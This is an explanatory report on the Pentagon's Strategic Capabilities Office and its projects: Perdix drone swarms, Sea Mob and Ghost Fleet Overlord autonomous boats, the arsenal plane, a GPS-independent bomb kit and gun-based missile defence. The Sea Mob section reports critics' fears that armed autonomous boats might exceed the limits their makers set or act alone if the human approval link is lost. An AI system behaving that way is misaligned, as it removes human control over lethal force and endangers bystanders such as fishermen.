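# The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office: Ash Carter's 2016 Disclosure and the Third Offset Strategy

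## What Carter disclosed in February 2016, and how the office worked

The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) is a small office in the US Department of Defense that finds new uses for weapons the American military already owns. Ash Carter set it up in August 2012, when he was deputy secretary of defense. Most of its projects are classified, but on 2 February 2016 Carter, by then secretary, praised the office and described four of its projects in a speech to the Economic Club of Washington.

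Carter's main subject was the budget that President Obama would release a week later, which included $582.7 billion for the Department of Defense in fiscal 2017 (beginning October 2016), $71.4 billion of it for research and development. After more than a decade of counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan, he wanted the department to prepare again for large, well-armed opponents. Carter (2016), in *Defense Secretary Ashton Carter Describes FY2017 $582.7 Billion Defense Budget*, listed five challenges, Russia and China first, then North Korea, Iran and the Islamic State. He warned that Russia and China were in some cases developing weapons meant to win quickly, before American forces could respond. Long-term research would take years to address this, but for the nearer term, he said, the department had "an office that we don't often talk about".

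Carter named four projects. SCO was fitting the tiny cameras and sensors found in smartphones to the small-diameter bomb, a light guided bomb, to give it another way to find its target. It had built micro-drones that a fighter jet can eject in flight, and self-driving boats. Both were meant to operate in swarms, whose vehicles coordinate with one another instead of each having a human pilot. SCO was also using ordinary Army howitzers and Navy deck guns to fire shells designed for an experimental electromagnetic gun, in order to shoot down incoming missiles. Finally, it was planning an "arsenal plane", one of the military's oldest aircraft types converted to carry a large stock of weapons and launch them at targets that newer fighters had found.

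This work was part of the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon began in 2014 to offset Chinese and Russian military advances with new technology, concepts and organisation. The strategy focused chiefly on artificial intelligence and autonomy (a machine's ability to choose its own actions within a task people set). SCO was the near-term part of the strategy, as the office's director explained in a talk covered in Pellerin's *DoD Strategic Capabilities Office is Near-Term Part of Third Offset*.

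### What was already public

Several accounts describe the speech as revealing a secret organisation. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that Carter had "revealed the existence" of a "previously classified" office. Aviation Week's *Out Of The Shadows* (2016) also says the office "was kept secret" until that morning.

The office was public knowledge before Carter's 2016 disclosure. The trade press reported on it within months of its founding, in Inside Defense's *New 'Strategic Capabilities' Office Imagines Ways To Deal With Emerging Threats* (2012), published on 11 October. The following April, the Pentagon gave the office's name and mission in an unclassified budget document, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Advanced Innovative Technologies* (2013), along with a request for $130 million to test a railgun (an electromagnetic gun) on land. The story that the office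 was secret may have survived because these budget documents, which list each office's planned spending line by line, are tedious to read.

By February 2015, a patient reader could have pieced together most of what Carter would say a year later. That month's edition of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Advanced Innovative Technologies* (2015) lists eight projects, including micro-drones capable of "autonomous swarming behavior", a boat project called Sea Mob, and missile defence using the Army's 155 mm howitzer and the Navy's five-inch gun. It also lists "Advanced Navigation", with weapon drop tests scheduled and the details withheld. The "Advanced Navigation" entry had first appeared, with even less explanation, in *Advanced Innovative Technologies* (2014). Of the projects Carter described, only the arsenal plane is missing from the 2015 list.

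Carter's deputy, Bob Work, had already spoken publicly about SCO in November 2015, at a defence conference in California. In the Department of Defense's transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work dates the beginning of Third Offset thinking to the founding of SCO and explains that the office looks for better uses of "the things that we have in the force now". When the moderator then pressed him for something the Pentagon had accomplished, Work declined to give examples of investments and promised to say more once the 2017 budget was finished.

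Carter kept that promise in his speech three months later. His disclosure consisted of giving an obscure office a prominent place in the year's main budget speech, adding the arsenal plane, and giving concrete facts where the budget books had generalities: the smartphone parts, a drone drop in Alaska from a jet at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, and a first howitzer shot a little over a month earlier. He told the audience that the department was discussing some of this "for the very first time". The contemporary headline that comes closest to the facts is "Hiding In Plain Sight", which ran over the account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Carter's Strategic Capabilities Office*. USNI News' *Little Known Pentagon Office Key to U.S. Military Competition with China, Russia* is also a fair description.

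The speech also allowed William Roper, SCO's director since August 2012, to speak publicly about the office. He had studied physics at Georgia Tech, earned a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford and joined SCO from missile defence, where his work included time at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, according to the career record in the House Armed Services Committee's *William B. Roper Jr* (2018). Within ten weeks of the speech he had briefed reporters at a round table and testified to a Senate subcommittee, his first appearance before lawmakers according to Defense Daily's *Secretive Pentagon Office Reveals New Technologies*. He told the subcommittee that the office had had "almost no public face" for three and a half years.

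### Starting from the weapon

Most of what outsiders know about SCO's method comes from the written statement for that hearing, on 12 April 2016. Roper (2016), in *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*, compared the American military to a football team that has used one successful playbook for too long. Adversaries have studied some twenty years of American operations in the Middle East, as a rival team studies game film, and have built weapons to counter what they saw. In the analogy, a good team responds by keeping its players and adding trick plays, which it was SCO's job to invent.

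SCO reversed the usual order of weapons buying. Normally a military service identifies a need, writes requirements for a system to meet it, and then develops that system, often for more than a decade. SCO started with an existing missile or aircraft and asked what else it might do. Roper thought this constraint helped. The size, weight and electrical power of an existing weapon rule out most ideas early and give a clear reason to stop a project that will not fit.

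In each budget cycle, SCO aimed to propose five or six new concepts to the Pentagon's leaders, using intelligence about opponents and advice from its own small teams at the Pacific and European commands. Each concept had to win its own money. The office had a flat $16 million a year for analysis and testing overhead. Without new concepts, Roper said in July 2016 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, "eventually we evaporate and go away", as Freedberg reported in *Strategic Capabilities Office Is 'Buying Time' For Offset*. If a concept won funding, SCO paid for a prototype over two to four years. The work took place inside the service programme office that already managed the weapon, so the engineers who would be responsible for the result built it from the start.

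The office then handed the project over to a military service, a step the Pentagon calls transition. "The transition occurs when our money runs out," Roper told Defense Daily. From then on the service had to pay, ideally by making the new capability a program of record, with its own approved line in the service's budget.

Working inside other offices also kept SCO small. In April 2016, fewer than 40 people managed a budget request of $902 million. They were six government employees, about 20 contract engineers, and 13 military personnel and other staff on loan, according to a Department of Defense news article (2016).

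Roper sorted the projects by how each produced a new capability. The simplest approach is repurposing, which means modifying a system for a mission it was not designed for. His best example was the Standard Missile-6, which the Navy bought to defend ships against aircraft and missiles. SCO and the Navy changed its software so that it could also sink ships, which gave the Navy a choice of role for the more than 600 such missiles in its 2017 budget. The change required no new production line. Repurposing is attractive mainly because a modification that works can spread quickly through an existing stockpile.

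Another approach combines systems into teams that can do what no single system can. The arsenal plane is the clearest example. It would carry weapons for stealth fighters, which can get close to a defended target but carry few of their own. The remaining approach adds commercial technology to old equipment, as with the smartphone sensors on bombs. Roper told reporters he expected this approach to give the department the most trouble. He said the market may be on the third generation of a commercial product by the time the Pentagon is ready to use the first.

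The routes overlap in practice. The missile-defence gun used a Navy round, an Army howitzer and a ground-based version of an Air Force fighter radar. Roper called this a "Frankenstein architecture" in *DoD Tech Transformation Holds Surprises for U.S. Adversaries* (2016), the second of the Department of Defense's two articles on SCO.

Roper counted 15 projects containing 23 separate capabilities in the office's first three and a half years. Six of the 23 would transition by the end of 2016, and none had failed to transition. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the other 17 were still in development and had not yet reached the handover dates at which they could fail. Outsiders could not check much of the rest either. After the hearing Roper would name only one of the six, the anti-ship Standard Missile-6, because the others were classified. The count is good evidence that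 the office was busy and that the services were willing partners, but weak evidence about how many ideas would end up with troops.

### The money

The Pentagon requested $902 million for SCO in fiscal 2017, a large sum for such a small staff. The request was only about 1.3% of the $71.4 billion for research and development and 0.15% of Carter's total budget of $582.7 billion.

Roper's statement divides the money by who would carry out the work: 36% for Navy projects (about $325 million), 24% for the Air Force ($216 million), 18% for the Army ($162 million) and 22% for other defence organisations ($198 million). He told Defense Daily that the needs of the regional commands set the ratio. The shares are a poor guide to who would benefit because, he said, money that went to one service often paid for something another service would use.

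Roper's official biography, which appears in Women in Aerospace's *Dr. William Bruce Roper* and the University of Mississippi's *Will Roper*, says SCO's annual budget had grown from $50 million to $900 million since 2012. The budget books show some of this growth but not the initial $50 million, because SCO's main budget line had no money before fiscal 2014. The Pentagon requested $130 million for that line in fiscal 2014 and $190 million in fiscal 2015. A separate line for studies, covered in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Advanced Innovative Analysis and Concepts*, added $60 million to the 2015 request.

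The jump came in the request for fiscal 2016. The Pentagon asked for $469.8 million for the main line, up from the $76 million it had planned for that year a year earlier. Of the new total, $270 million (58%) was for the railgun experiment, which SCO had widened to include conventional artillery. The swarming drones and boats were to get about $45 million between them.

### Showing and hiding

Carter described SCO's work to an audience in a hotel ballroom, although the point of the office was surprise. He gave part of the reason when he said that, to deter an advanced opponent, the United States must "have, and be seen to have" the ability to impose costs that the opponent would not accept. A weapon cannot deter Beijing or Moscow if nobody there knows about it.

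Roper developed this into a small theory, starting from where his football analogy fails. No team stays home because its opponent looks strong, so a coach has no reason to show a trick play before the game. A military would much rather avoid a war altogether, so it needs two stocks of capabilities: "war reserves", which it hides to help it win, and "deterrence reserves", which it shows so that it doesn't have to fight. SCO's second mission was to decide which capabilities belonged in each stock. The biography lists three possible purposes for showing a capability before a conflict: to increase an opponent's doubt, to impose costs on him, or to maintain deterrence.

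The objection to disclosing a weapon is that rivals can start work on defeating it. Senator Bill Nelson of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was enthusiastic about SCO's work but refused to ask Roper anything in open session at the April hearing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative* (2016), records his reason as "our enemies' spies are listening to what you say today". Roper's own case for SCO strengthens the objection. If rivals caught up by watching American forces for twenty years, explaining the next set of tricks in public seems to give them more to study.

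Roper granted much of this in his answer. He told Nelson there was "no easy math" for deciding whether to show a capability. But he said a department that hid every surprise would be favouring fighting a war over preventing one, and it now had to deter both China and Russia. Much of SCO's portfolio, he added, was still "behind the door, and deeply so", and he had assured reporters that this included the best of it. He had also told them he wanted the world to see from the projects made public that the Pentagon could regain an advantage quickly, without a 14-year development programme.

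The reply works better for some projects than others, and best for the missile-defence guns. Roper wanted opponents to believe that they could not overwhelm a base simply by firing more missiles at it. A rival who believes this must buy many more missiles or find another plan, and knowing how the gun works makes neither easy. The navigation kit is a harder case. An opponent who learns of it knows that jamming satellite signals may no longer protect a target, which could discourage him from relying on jammers. But he also learns that the bomb now carries cameras, which he can try to blind.

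A modification that can be made across an existing stockpile, such as the anti-ship missile, leaves a rival little time between learning of it and facing it. The arsenal plane would take longer. Roper's schedule had a prototype by fiscal 2020, four years after Carter described the idea. Until then the United States would have only a plan to show, which could deter rivals only if they believed the Pentagon would finish it, and they would have the same four years to prepare. Neither Carter nor Roper offered public evidence that China or Russia had changed course because of the disclosures. Such evidence would probably be classified if it existed, so its absence proves little.

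Publicity also had more obvious uses at home. Carter was presenting a budget that Congress had yet to approve, in the administration's last year, and SCO wanted ideas from companies that had never heard of it. After the speech, Roper began courting the public and industry, Defense News reported that September. The office also made its first broad appeal to industry for ways to repurpose existing weapons, which The Maritime Executive covered in *New "Take Risk" Office Rebuilds Navy's Arsenal*. By November, Roper was telling Aviation Week that the publicity had brought in innovative proposals. He said most of the office's work would still stay secret because his first loyalty was to the commanders, "and they need surprises".

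## Swarming drones and self-driving boats

Carter presented the micro-drones and the self-driving boats as one project on "swarming autonomous vehicles", but SCO ran them separately, with different partners and different outcomes.

### Perdix

Fast jets are poorly suited to searching because they cannot circle slowly over a valley or a stretch of coast, and in defended areas every pass puts the pilot at risk. Roper described this problem to the Senate in April 2016. SCO's answer was Perdix, a drone small enough to hold in one hand. A fighter could drop many of them and leave them to search.

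Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the first Perdix drone, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for military use in 2013. The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* gives a weight of 290 grams, a wingspan of 30 centimetres, a speed of 40 to 60 knots and an endurance of just over 20 minutes. One drone can fly only about 20 nautical miles (37 km) before its battery runs out, so a useful search needs many of them. The office kept each one cheap by using commercial electronics and a 3D-printed body, and produced a new generation every six or seven months.

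Fighters already carry dispensers that eject flares to distract heat-seeking missiles. SCO packed each Perdix into a protective, flare-sized canister. Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet's Flare Dispensers* (2016) describes Roper showing the canister to reporters. The dispenser has no heating or power, so the drone had to survive temperatures of about 40 degrees below zero. It also had to survive ejection at up to nine-tenths of the speed of sound. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD's Pathfinder to Progressive Projects*, Roper explained that the drone starts up as it falls and has to determine its orientation. Because commercial parts vary, its software also corrects for small differences in weight between drones. Soldiers could also launch the same drone by throwing it.

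Perdix is a swarm because its drones divide tasks among themselves. Each one reports its position and current action to the others by radio. In *Military Drones*, a report on CBS's *60 Minutes*, Roper demonstrated this with eight drones ordered to fly down a road as a team. The drones exchanged messages many times a second while their software split up the job. The software used a split that was good enough because speed mattered more than finding the best one.

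A Perdix swarm has no leader whose loss could break up the whole group. If one drone fails, the others detect the gap and carry on as a smaller team, and they can also take in a drone that joins late. SCO called this "self-healing". The design gets harder to run as the swarm grows, because every drone communicates with every other. There are 190 pairs of drones in a swarm of 20 and 5,253 in a swarm of 103. One broadcast can reach many receivers, so radio traffic need not grow as steeply as the number of pairs, but a design that works with 20 drones still may not work with 100.

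Human operators still chose the task and the place. They called "plays", such as watching a field, and the software decided only how to carry them out. Perdix could not switch to a different play, and SCO argued that this let an operator predict what the swarm would do without steering any part of it. The "collective decision-making" in the Pentagon's publicity was therefore fairly modest, since it meant deciding which drone went where.

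The Air Force Test Pilot School first dropped Perdix from an F-16 in September 2014. A year later SCO took the drones to Northern Edge, a military exercise in Alaska. Roper told the Senate that SCO had flown five generations by April 2016, including 150 drones at Northern Edge. According to the Department of Defense, he had told reporters that spring that the largest swarm there had 20 drones. SCO's fact sheet lists 90 missions at the exercise, including searches over land and sea. The gap between 90 missions and 150 drones may only reflect different ways of counting, or it may reflect failures, since Roper later acknowledged that cold destroyed or silenced a significant number of early drones.

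In October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornets released 103 drones at China Lake, a Navy weapons range in California. The drones formed a swarm and flew in changing formations. The Department of Defense announced the result in January 2017, after CBS had broadcast it. In *'60 Minutes' showcases work at China Lake*, an account from the Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), test engineer Alex Ordway said the swarm was more than three times the size of any known earlier one, whether launched from the air or the ground. Carter seems to have been referring to this test when he told a Washington audience that swarming had taken a "large step forward just this week", a remark Air & Space Forces Magazine reported without further detail.

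Roper's team removed drones from the swarm in flight to see whether the others would detect the change, then returned them to see whether they could rejoin. Any drone that did not respond within 60 seconds received a shutdown signal. More than 90% of the drones survived the ejection. The team also wrote the final manoeuvre at the range in a matter of hours and loaded it into the drones there. Roper was proud of this, and it shows how quickly SCO could adapt the software, but it also means that the final manoeuvre ran on code that had undergone very little testing.

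Conditions at China Lake were easier than the ones SCO had designed for. CBS reported that the jets were flying at almost the speed of sound, but the Pentagon's figures are Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius. The announcement mentions no weapons, jamming or opponent. The lack of jamming matters most because the drones coordinate by radio, and an enemy who cuts the links may face a hundred separate drones with 20 minutes of battery. CBS suggested that Perdix could confuse air defences, jam radar or hunt for fleeing terrorists, but the test did not try any of these uses.

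The most pointed criticism at the time was of the publicity. TWZ's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* faulted the CBS report as closer to advertising than to journalism. Roper had said on camera that his first reaction to letting CBS film was that it "sounds like a horrible idea", because the test might fail in public. He agreed because he did not want fear of failure to be the only reason to refuse, and he wanted the world to see the Pentagon doing new things. The swarm could have failed in front of the cameras, so this is a fair answer to the charge of stage management, though it doesn't make the test any more like combat.

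After China Lake, SCO intended to hand the Perdix drone to the Air Force by the end of September 2017, according to ExecutiveGov's *William Roper DoD to Develop Swarming Micro Drone Tech for Air Force*. SCO and the Defense Innovation Unit-Experimental, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, were looking for firms that could build 1,000 drones within the year. According to CBS News' *Preview*, the military could field them in 2017.

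Eight months after the test, Roper sounded less definite. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps and special operations forces were all interested, but none had decided what it wanted, and he would not ask a partner to commit before it knew what it was getting. SCO was still designing the seventh generation of drones and had only begun to think about what they should carry. Roper hoped the new version might include software that learns. That would have complicated SCO's main reassurance about control, because an operator can predict a fixed play more easily than behaviour that changes with experience.

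That interview seems to be the last detailed public account of Perdix. A few years later, in Defense Daily's *DIU Director Proposes Swarming Drones as Candidate for Future AFWERX Prime Program*, the head of the same innovation unit was still only proposing swarming drones for a future Air Force effort to attract commercial investment. There is no clear public evidence that any service bought or fielded Perdix, or that SCO formally ended it. Its software may have gone into classified work. Swarms have been slow to reach combat elsewhere too. In CBS News' *Drone swarms*, Oleksandr Kamyshin, the architect of Ukraine's drone programme, said Ukraine and Russia were both close to having swarms that use artificial intelligence, but "none got there yet".

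### Sea Mob

A warship puts costly sensors, weapons and a crew into one hull, so sending it to investigate something dangerous puts all of them at risk. Roper wanted such ships to act as motherships for groups of small uncrewed boats that would scout ahead. SCO would get those boats by fitting ones the Navy already owned with a kit, based on commercial parts, that made them autonomous.

Carter said the boats' software built on algorithms that had flown, in a much more primitive form, on "the Mars lander". In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, traced the connection to the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, rather than a lander. A command from Earth to stop a rover from tipping over a rock would have arrived ten minutes too late, so engineers gave the rovers sensors and software to steer around obstacles themselves. Navy scientists then asked a team that had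 worked on those sensors to help them build autonomous vessels.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed the resulting system, which uses six cameras in a ring around the mast to watch the sea. A computer compares the images with a library of ships and sea scenes. The Navy first tried it in 2009 on a single vessel. The harder work came later, because a boat, unlike a rover on still ground, has to cope with waves, weather and other traffic. By 2014 the laboratory had added algorithms that let several boats pool what their cameras saw. Each boat then used the shared picture to choose its own action, much as each Perdix does.

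The Navy first wanted robot boats for defence. In 2000 two suicide bombers had rammed the destroyer USS Cole with a small boat full of explosives, killing 17 sailors, and a screen of robot boats might stop a similar attack. In August 2014 the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science agency, demonstrated the idea on the James River in Virginia. Federal News Network's *Office of Naval Research rolls out new technology* (2015) reports that as many as 13 boats practised escorting a ship and intercepting intruders, some autonomously and some by remote control. The demonstration interested SCO. According to the Center for Public Integrity, SCO sped up the work and steered it towards possible attack roles, which Carter did not mention when he spoke of fleet defence and surveillance.

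In April 2016 Roper reported SCO's first public result, an 800 km transit by an 11-metre rigid-hull inflatable boat. That is a respectable distance for a small boat and good evidence that the kit could navigate and keep running. Roper mentioned only one boat, so the result doesn't show that the boats could swarm. That July he told Freedberg that the kits were still works in progress.

Sea Mob, by then a Marine Corps programme, held its swarm test in October 2018 off Wallops Island, Virginia. About half a dozen uncrewed 35-foot (nearly 11-metre) inflatables ran through the shallows. They sensed their surroundings, exchanged data and took up positions from which heavy machine guns on their bows could, in theory, cover troops landing on a beach. People familiar with the test, speaking anonymously, called it a success and a milestone. Neither the Marine Corps nor the head of the Office of Naval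 Research would discuss it, so no performance figures are public. The published account does not describe any firing.

Sea Mob raised more serious concerns than Perdix because of those guns. One source said the software was progressing from identifying ships to judging from their movements whether they were friendly or a threat. Critics inside and outside the military feared that these judgements would be unpredictable, that an enemy might hack the code, or that a machine might exceed the limits its makers had set. Officials replied that people still had to approve any use of lethal force, and that they had no firm plans to change this. Bob Work, who had left the Pentagon by then, accepted that machines would sometimes make mistakes, but said they should be tested until people had good grounds to trust them. He added that weapons with narrow purposes would attack only what their makers had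 specified.

Rear Admiral David Hahn, who led the Office of Naval Research, argued that little of this was new. Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that tracks and shoots down incoming missiles without human help, for about 30 years. The comparison holds for speed and for trust in machines, but Sea Mob has a harder job identifying targets. A missile racing towards a warship is almost certainly hostile, whereas a small boat near a beach may belong to a fisherman. The promise of human approval also depends on a working radio link. Commanders expect to lose such links in a war, and the officials' replies did not settle whether an armed boat would then hold its fire or act alone.

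Public reporting on Sea Mob ends in 2019, when the programme was still in development, and there is no record that it was fielded. Two sources told the Center for Public Integrity that the Navy was adapting its control system for flying drones and the Army was adapting it for land vehicles. The Navy began low-rate production of a newer small autonomous boat in January 2025, but that boat came through the Defense Innovation Unit and has no evident link to Sea Mob.

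### Ghost Fleet Overlord

Meanwhile, SCO began converting much larger vessels. Its Ghost Fleet Overlord program, started in 2018, fitted large commercial ships with sensors, autonomy software, communications, and machinery reliable enough to run for weeks without a crew to repair it. Sea Mob came from the same office and used the same basic method, but any further connection is a guess, because neither Sea Mob nor its software appears in the Navy's accounts of Overlord.

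The first ship, Ranger, sailed from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast in October 2020. The second, Nomad, followed in 2021 and covered 4,421 nautical miles (8,188 km), ten times as far as the inflatable. According to the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021), Nomad spent 98% of that distance in autonomous mode, while sailors supervised from a centre on shore. Both ships went through the Panama Canal in manual mode. The other 2% of Nomad's trip, about 88 nautical miles, may include the canal, where narrow, busy water makes autonomy hardest.

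SCO handed both ships to the Navy on 3 March 2022. By then they had travelled 28,982 nautical miles (about 53,700 km) in autonomous mode, according to *Strategic Capabilities Office transfers Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels to U.S. Navy* (2022), from NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding command. This is the clearest documented handover among SCO's autonomous vehicles, but the ships were test vessels. The Navy wanted them for experiments that would shape its planned medium and large uncrewed vessels, which it still had to design and buy.

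The Navy added two more prototypes, Mariner and Vanguard. The shipbuilder Austal USA designed Vanguard for autonomy from the start, whereas SCO had converted existing ships. Vanguard launched in January 2024, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Announces Launch of Vanguard Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2024). In August 2025, the U.S. Navy's *Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels (OUSV)* (2025) listed Vanguard as still under construction, Ranger and Mariner as based at Port Hueneme, California, and Nomad as retired. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Ghost Fleet Overlord* adds that the Navy sold Nomad for $2.11 million in 2024 and that the ship returned to commercial work. A Navy division operated Ranger under its first commander, whose tour ended in February 2026, according to DVIDS's *Commander Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Concludes Early Command Tour* (2026).

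The ships that Overlord was meant to prepare for took longer. In fiscal 2025 the Navy merged its medium and large designs into one programme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program*, the Navy cancelled that programme seven months after unveiling it, although Congress had provided $2.1 billion, and invited companies to offer their own medium-sized vessels. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* that the Navy announced plans in September 2026 to order 30 of them, ten from each of three companies. A month later, Seck (2026) covered what the headline called a first deployment in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*. Overlord ships had already sailed to Japan and Australia for a 2023 exercise,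 so "first" presumably means the first outside an experiment.

SCO took four years to get from an idea to two working ships, and the Navy took another four and a half years to place an order.

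## The arsenal plane and smart munitions

In the other projects Carter described in 2016, SCO wanted to deliver more weapons, or cheaper ones, using aircraft, bombs and guns that the services already owned.

### The arsenal plane

Stealth fighters have to carry their weapons inside the body, because bombs and missiles hanging under the wings would show up on radar, so they have room for only a few. Large bombers can carry many more. According to Cohen's *Hypersonic Weapons, Battle Management Now Part of Arsenal Plane Discussions*, the B-1 carries 24 weapons, and the Air Force has considered raising that to 40. But the older bombers are easy for air defences to find.

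SCO proposed to pair the fighters with the arsenal plane over a data link, with the arsenal plane firing from a safe distance. Roper told the Senate that the fighters could then keep watching targets without landing to rearm. The arrangement depends on the link, because the arsenal plane needs target information from the fighters. It also depends on a large supply of long-range missiles, because short-range bombs can't reach targets from that distance.

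SCO was slow to say which aircraft it would convert. Later in February 2016, Lieutenant General Mike Holmes, who oversaw the Air Force's plans and requirements, declined to say whether it would be a B-52, a B-1 or something else. "We want to keep our options open," he told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Arsenal of Technocracy*. Roper still had not picked one that September, according to Breaking Defense's *Arsenal Plane Pick Still In The Air* (2016). An Air Force artist's impression combined the eight-engined wing of a B-52 with the fuselage of a C-130 cargo plane, so it did not indicate a choice. Roper told reporters that only the engineering work would show which aircraft did the job best, FlightGlobal reported.

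He had promised the Senate an operational prototype by fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019. A month into that fiscal year, the Air Force was still debating what an arsenal plane should be. General Timothy Ray, who commanded the bomber force, told Cohen that experiments would take place over the next few years. Nothing public suggests that SCO completed its prototype on time.

By then Roper had left SCO to run the Air Force's weapons buying, and he defined the arsenal plane more loosely, suggesting that the term might depend on how the Air Force used an aircraft. He said a B-52 full of hypersonic missiles was "almost a missileer instead of a bomber". That reasonably describes where the bomber force was heading, but under this definition the Air Force could have an arsenal plane without SCO converting any aircraft. When Ray raised the idea of a new design, Roper said the budget probably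 would not allow one soon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Meanwhile, the Air Force found a simpler way to launch many missiles from a large aircraft. In 2019 it began Rapid Dragon, a series of experiments in dropping cruise missiles from cargo planes. The crew pushes a pallet of missiles out of the back, as in any other airdrop. A parachute opens, the missiles drop out of their container, and each one starts its engine, pulls up and flies to its target. The experiments used pallets of six missiles for the C-130 and nine for the larger C-17, and included a live-fire test in Florida in December 2021.

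In 2026 the Air Force made the idea a program of record called Dragon Cart, which it plans to field in 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Field Cruise Missiles on Cargo Plane Pallets in 2027*. That November, senior leaders said they were about to use the method, Cox (2026) reported in *C-17s Will Soon Be Armed With Pallets of Cruise Missiles*.

It is safer to call Dragon Cart a relative of SCO's arsenal plane than its outcome. The two look alike, but there is little evidence that one led to the other. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the idea for Dragon Cart to the Air Force Research Laboratory and does not mention SCO. SCO also meant to convert an aircraft, whereas the laboratory's *Rapid Dragon Delivers Palletized Cruise Missile from Cargo Aircraft* (2021) describes launching from existing planes "without aircraft modifications", so a C-17 can fire missiles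 one day and haul freight the next. The best argument for a connection is circumstantial. Roper was running Air Force acquisition when Rapid Dragon began, at a time when the service was considering the C-130 as an arsenal plane.

The arsenal plane concept depends heavily on the price of missiles. The Air Force wants to spend $12 billion over five years on nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles, or about $430,000 each. Some are for pallets and others would be carried under aircraft.

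### The bomb navigation kit

The Small Diameter Bomb and the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, both navigate by GPS. Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out. Roper noted that such bombs worked well against terrorists but less well in regions where an enemy could block GPS.

A bomb that loses the signal can fall back on motion sensors. They measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer uses these measurements to work out how far the bomb has moved since its release. Small errors add up, so the estimate drifts. A camera can correct the drift if the computer matches the view below to stored images of the area, or recognises the target itself. Smartphones had made both kinds of sensor tiny and cheap. Neither Carter nor Roper explained SCO's software, but such systems usually work this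 way. Their main weakness is that cloud, smoke or darkness can hide the landmarks the camera needs.

Carter said the parts would eventually form a modular kit that worked with many other weapons. In April 2016 SCO was still building a prototype with the Air Force. Roper pointed out that the Air Force's 2017 budget contained more than 37,000 weapons that could take the kit. He was describing an option if the kit worked, not a commitment to convert any of them.

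### Guns against missiles

SCO's missile-defence gun began with the Navy's railgun, which uses powerful electric currents to drive a projectile between two metal rails. The Navy started developing the railgun in 2005 and had spent $954.6 million on it by 2021, plus another $141.9 million on a guided projectile to fire from it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2021). The projectile weighs about 28 pounds (13 kg). Fired from a Navy five-inch gun, it reaches roughly three times the speed of sound, which is half its speed from the railgun but more than twice the speed of a normal shell.

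SCO judged this fast enough. The Laser Wars newsletter article *The Second Life of the Pentagon's Magic Bullet* quotes Bob Work telling lawmakers in May 2016 that powder guns achieved "almost as much" as the railgun and could be ready much sooner.

Vincent Sabio, who managed the project at SCO, explained the need for it in Breaking Defense's *$86,000 + 5,600 MPH = Hyper Velocity Missile Defense* (2018). Interceptor missiles such as the Patriot need bulky launchers that an enemy can spot and count. If a base has 50 interceptors, the enemy needs at most 51 missiles to get one through, or 26 if the defenders follow the usual practice of firing two interceptors at each incoming missile. Guns would make that number harder to calculate, because they are mobile and numerous and can draw on a much larger stock of ammunition.

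They would also be cheaper to fire if the estimates were right. The Navy put the price of a projectile at about $85,000, compared with roughly $3 million for a Patriot, or about 35 times as much. However, each projectile is less likely to hit, so the gunners would have to fire several. If each round has a chance *p* of destroying the target, the chance that at least one of *n* rounds does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Sabio did not give a real value for *p*.

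| Chance that one round destroys the target | Rounds needed for a 90% chance | Cost at $85,000 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | $0.6 million |
| 10% | 22 | $1.9 million |
| 5% | 45 | $3.8 million |

Even if nineteen in twenty rounds missed, engaging a target with the gun would cost less than firing two Patriots at it. But the formula overstates the gun's effectiveness because it treats every shot as independent. If the radar's estimate of the target's path is wrong, all the rounds may miss.

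Rate of fire is another limit. The Army's current version fires up to eight rounds a minute, according to Defence Industry Europe's *BAE Systems presents 155 mm MDACS artillery system for air defense*. At that rate, one gun would need more than two and a half minutes to fire 22 rounds. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h covers about 40 km in that time. Eight guns could fire the 22 rounds in under half a minute, but all eight would then be needed for one missile.

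The price per round also leaves out the rest of the system. Sabio's first fire-control radar cost $23 million and covered a quarter of the sky, so covering all of it would take four radars, at $92 million, though Patriots need costly radars too. The $85,000 price was also only an estimate. Laser Wars reports that the Navy asked for about $24.7 million for fiscal 2024 to buy 22 projectiles for trials, or $1.1 million each. At that price, 22 rounds would cost as much as eight Patriots, although small batches are expensive and some of the money may have paid for the trials themselves.

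The early Paladin howitzer tests that Carter announced showed that the gun could fire the projectile and that its range increased significantly, but they did not involve shooting anything down. In January 2018 Sabio expected to show within a year that the projectile could steer close enough to a manoeuvring target for the right warhead to have destroyed it, though SCO was not developing that warhead.

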